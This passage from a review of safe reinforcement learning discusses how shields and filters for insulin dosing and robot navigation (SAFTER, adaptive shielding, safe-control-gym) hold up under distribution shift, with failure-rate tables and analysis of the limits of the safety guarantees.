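| CRPO | +7.83 | +7.96 | +11.80 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.79 | +4.13 | +0.67 |
| FOCOPS | +3.07 | +3.48 | +5.44 |
| CUP | −0.22 | +4.22 | +3.66 |
| PCPO | −0.14 | +2.00 | +2.92 |

Time in range improved in 22 of the 24 cases, and the average change over all 24 was a gain of about 5.5 points. The paper's abstract reports gains of 13–14% for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but these come only from type 2 diabetes with a pump. Over all three conditions, PPO-Lagrangian gained about 9 points and CPO about 8. Those gains are enough to bring unseen patients to roughly the level that the training patients had without a shield.

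The shield's gains depend on the policy it is applied to. It chooses among doses that the policy already favors, so it could do little to improve PCPO. In patients without a pump, it also made glucose more variable with PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. Kwon and colleagues think this happens because the snacks used to treat low glucose make it rise sharply.

They also tested a simpler shield that follows fixed rules, such as withholding insulin when glucose is low and falling. For type 1 patients treated by CPO, it cut the rate of low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, while the predictive shield cut it only to 5.5%. But the simpler shield also raised the rate of high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1% and the risk index from 4.8 to 6.0, whereas the predictive shield lowered the risk index to 3.2. Someone who counted only low-glucose events would have chosen the shield that made patients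 worse off overall.

Kwon and colleagues prove that an action that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 over the prediction period with probability 1 − α. The proof assumes that, with the same probability, the model doesn't overestimate glucose by more than the safety margin. A shift in the patient's physiology could make that assumption fail, and they warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the predictions. The guarantee covers only two hours at a time. If each of the 84 two-hour periods in a week were safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole week would be safe with probability 0.43.

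### Tests on robots

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* evaluates algorithms in safe-control-gym on three safety metrics: constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer performance. The AI agent framework of Rabanser and colleagues instead treats robustness as a dimension of reliability. Under either label, measuring the three metrics separately is useful because a policy can have few violations in the conditions it trained in and many in others.

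Safe-control-gym makes such tests easy to set up. For example, it can randomize a robot's starting state and physical properties and apply outside forces such as wind. Safety Gym randomizes the starting state but not the physical properties, according to a comparison by Yuan and colleagues. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that safe-control-gym may be the better choice for research on moving policies from simulators to real robots.

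Yuan and colleagues tested robustness on a cart that has to balance a pole. PPO handled unfamiliar pole lengths better after training with many lengths. RAP, which trained against an adversary that disturbed its actions, was robust to random noise in its actions but less robust to a change in the pole's length. Robustness to one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another. These tests don't show how violation counts respond to a shift, because Yuan and colleagues report the counts separately, to show how violations fell with more training data.

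Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, show more clearly how failures increase with the size of a shift. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross five maps with round obstacles, then tested it on three new maps. The low-shift map has more obstacles and swaps the start and goal areas. The medium-shift map has narrower passages, and the high-shift map has obstacles of different sizes and shapes with even less space between them. An episode counts as a failure if the robot falls or hits an obstacle or outer wall.

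SAFTER filters actions during and after training. Before the robot carries out a command, the filter checks whether the robot could still brake to a halt without hitting anything. The table compares SAFTER's failure rates with those of three other filter-based methods.

| Method | Training maps | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 0.3% | 1.2% | 11.4% | 38.6% |
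| CBF-CF | 8.0% | 31.0% | 51.6% | 66.2% |
| SEA-Nav | 8.8% | 6.2% | 49.4% | 100% |
| CBF-RL | 9.3% | 25.2% | 36.6% | 53.6% |

A failure ends the episode, so subtracting these rates from 100% gives the share of episodes without a failure. The failure rates of CBF-CF, SEA-Nav and CBF-RL are within 1.3 points of each other on the training maps but range from 54% to 100% on the high-shift map. SAFTER had the lowest failure rate in both settings, so the training results correctly identified the best of the four methods. They did not predict the differences among the other three, or the increase in SAFTER's failure rate, which was more than 100 times higher on the high-shift map than in training.

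Each level of shift is tested on a single map, so the 500 test episodes per map give a fairly precise failure rate for that map but can't show how much the rate would vary between maps of similar difficulty. Cinun and Hu also ran 30 trials on each of two real courses, where SAFTER reached the goal in 73% and 77% of trials. With so few trials, the true success rate on the first course could be from about 54% to 88%.

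Cinun and Hu prove that their filter keeps the robot safe in a simplified mathematical model with continuous control. The simulated robot receives new commands only ten times a second, detects nothing beyond 5 meters and doesn't move exactly as the model assumes, so the failures don't contradict the proof. But they show that a guarantee about a model may be weak evidence that a robot will be safe in a crowded space.

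Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) tested a shield on robots and tasks from Safety-Gymnasium in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. They varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between episodes. Training values ranged from 0.3 to 1.7, and test values were more extreme, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The shield estimates the current physics from the robot's recent movements, predicts where each possible action would lead, and allows a margin for error.

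Plots of the test results show that the shield, combined with a training method that discourages unsafe actions, kept violations low and returns high. CPO also had few violations but earned less reward. The other algorithms varied more, even though they received the true physical values as inputs. The test environments also had more obstacles than the training ones, so the results don't separate the effect of the change in dynamics from that of the change in layout.

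The same paper proves a limit on the average fraction of unsafe steps:

fraction of unsafe steps ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ).

Here δ is the highest probability that a prediction is wrong by more than the margin, and ε allows for situations in which the shield finds no safe action. The experiments set δ to 0.02. Even if a safe action is always available and ε is 0, the limit is 2% of steps, or 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. That is within the usual cost limit of 25, but it still allows a violation in every episode. As with the glucose shield, the result also depends on the predictions staying accurate when conditions change.

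There is less evidence on shifts in observations. Safe-control-gym can add noise to a robot's observations, but Yuan and colleagues report robustness results only for pole length and action noise. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) varies observation noise in a simulation of a car merging into traffic. But the density, speed and aggressiveness of the traffic change at the same time, so we can't tell from the results how much the noise matters.

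Tomashevskiy is mainly concerned with what happens just after a change. An agent that keeps learning may eventually become safe again, but it can have a burst of violations before it adapts. Suppose conditions change every 25 episodes, and the agent takes 25 unsafe steps in the first episode after each change and none in the rest. It averages one unsafe step per episode, which hides the danger after every change.

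Tomashevskiy therefore counts violations in short periods after each change, and reports that anticipating changes and restricting the agent's actions reduces violations mainly in those periods. In the standard setup, however, traffic conditions have a 50% chance of changing at every step, so they last only two steps on average and the agent hardly has time to recover before the next change. A test with longer stable periods would show more clearly whether violations come in bursts and how quickly they stop.
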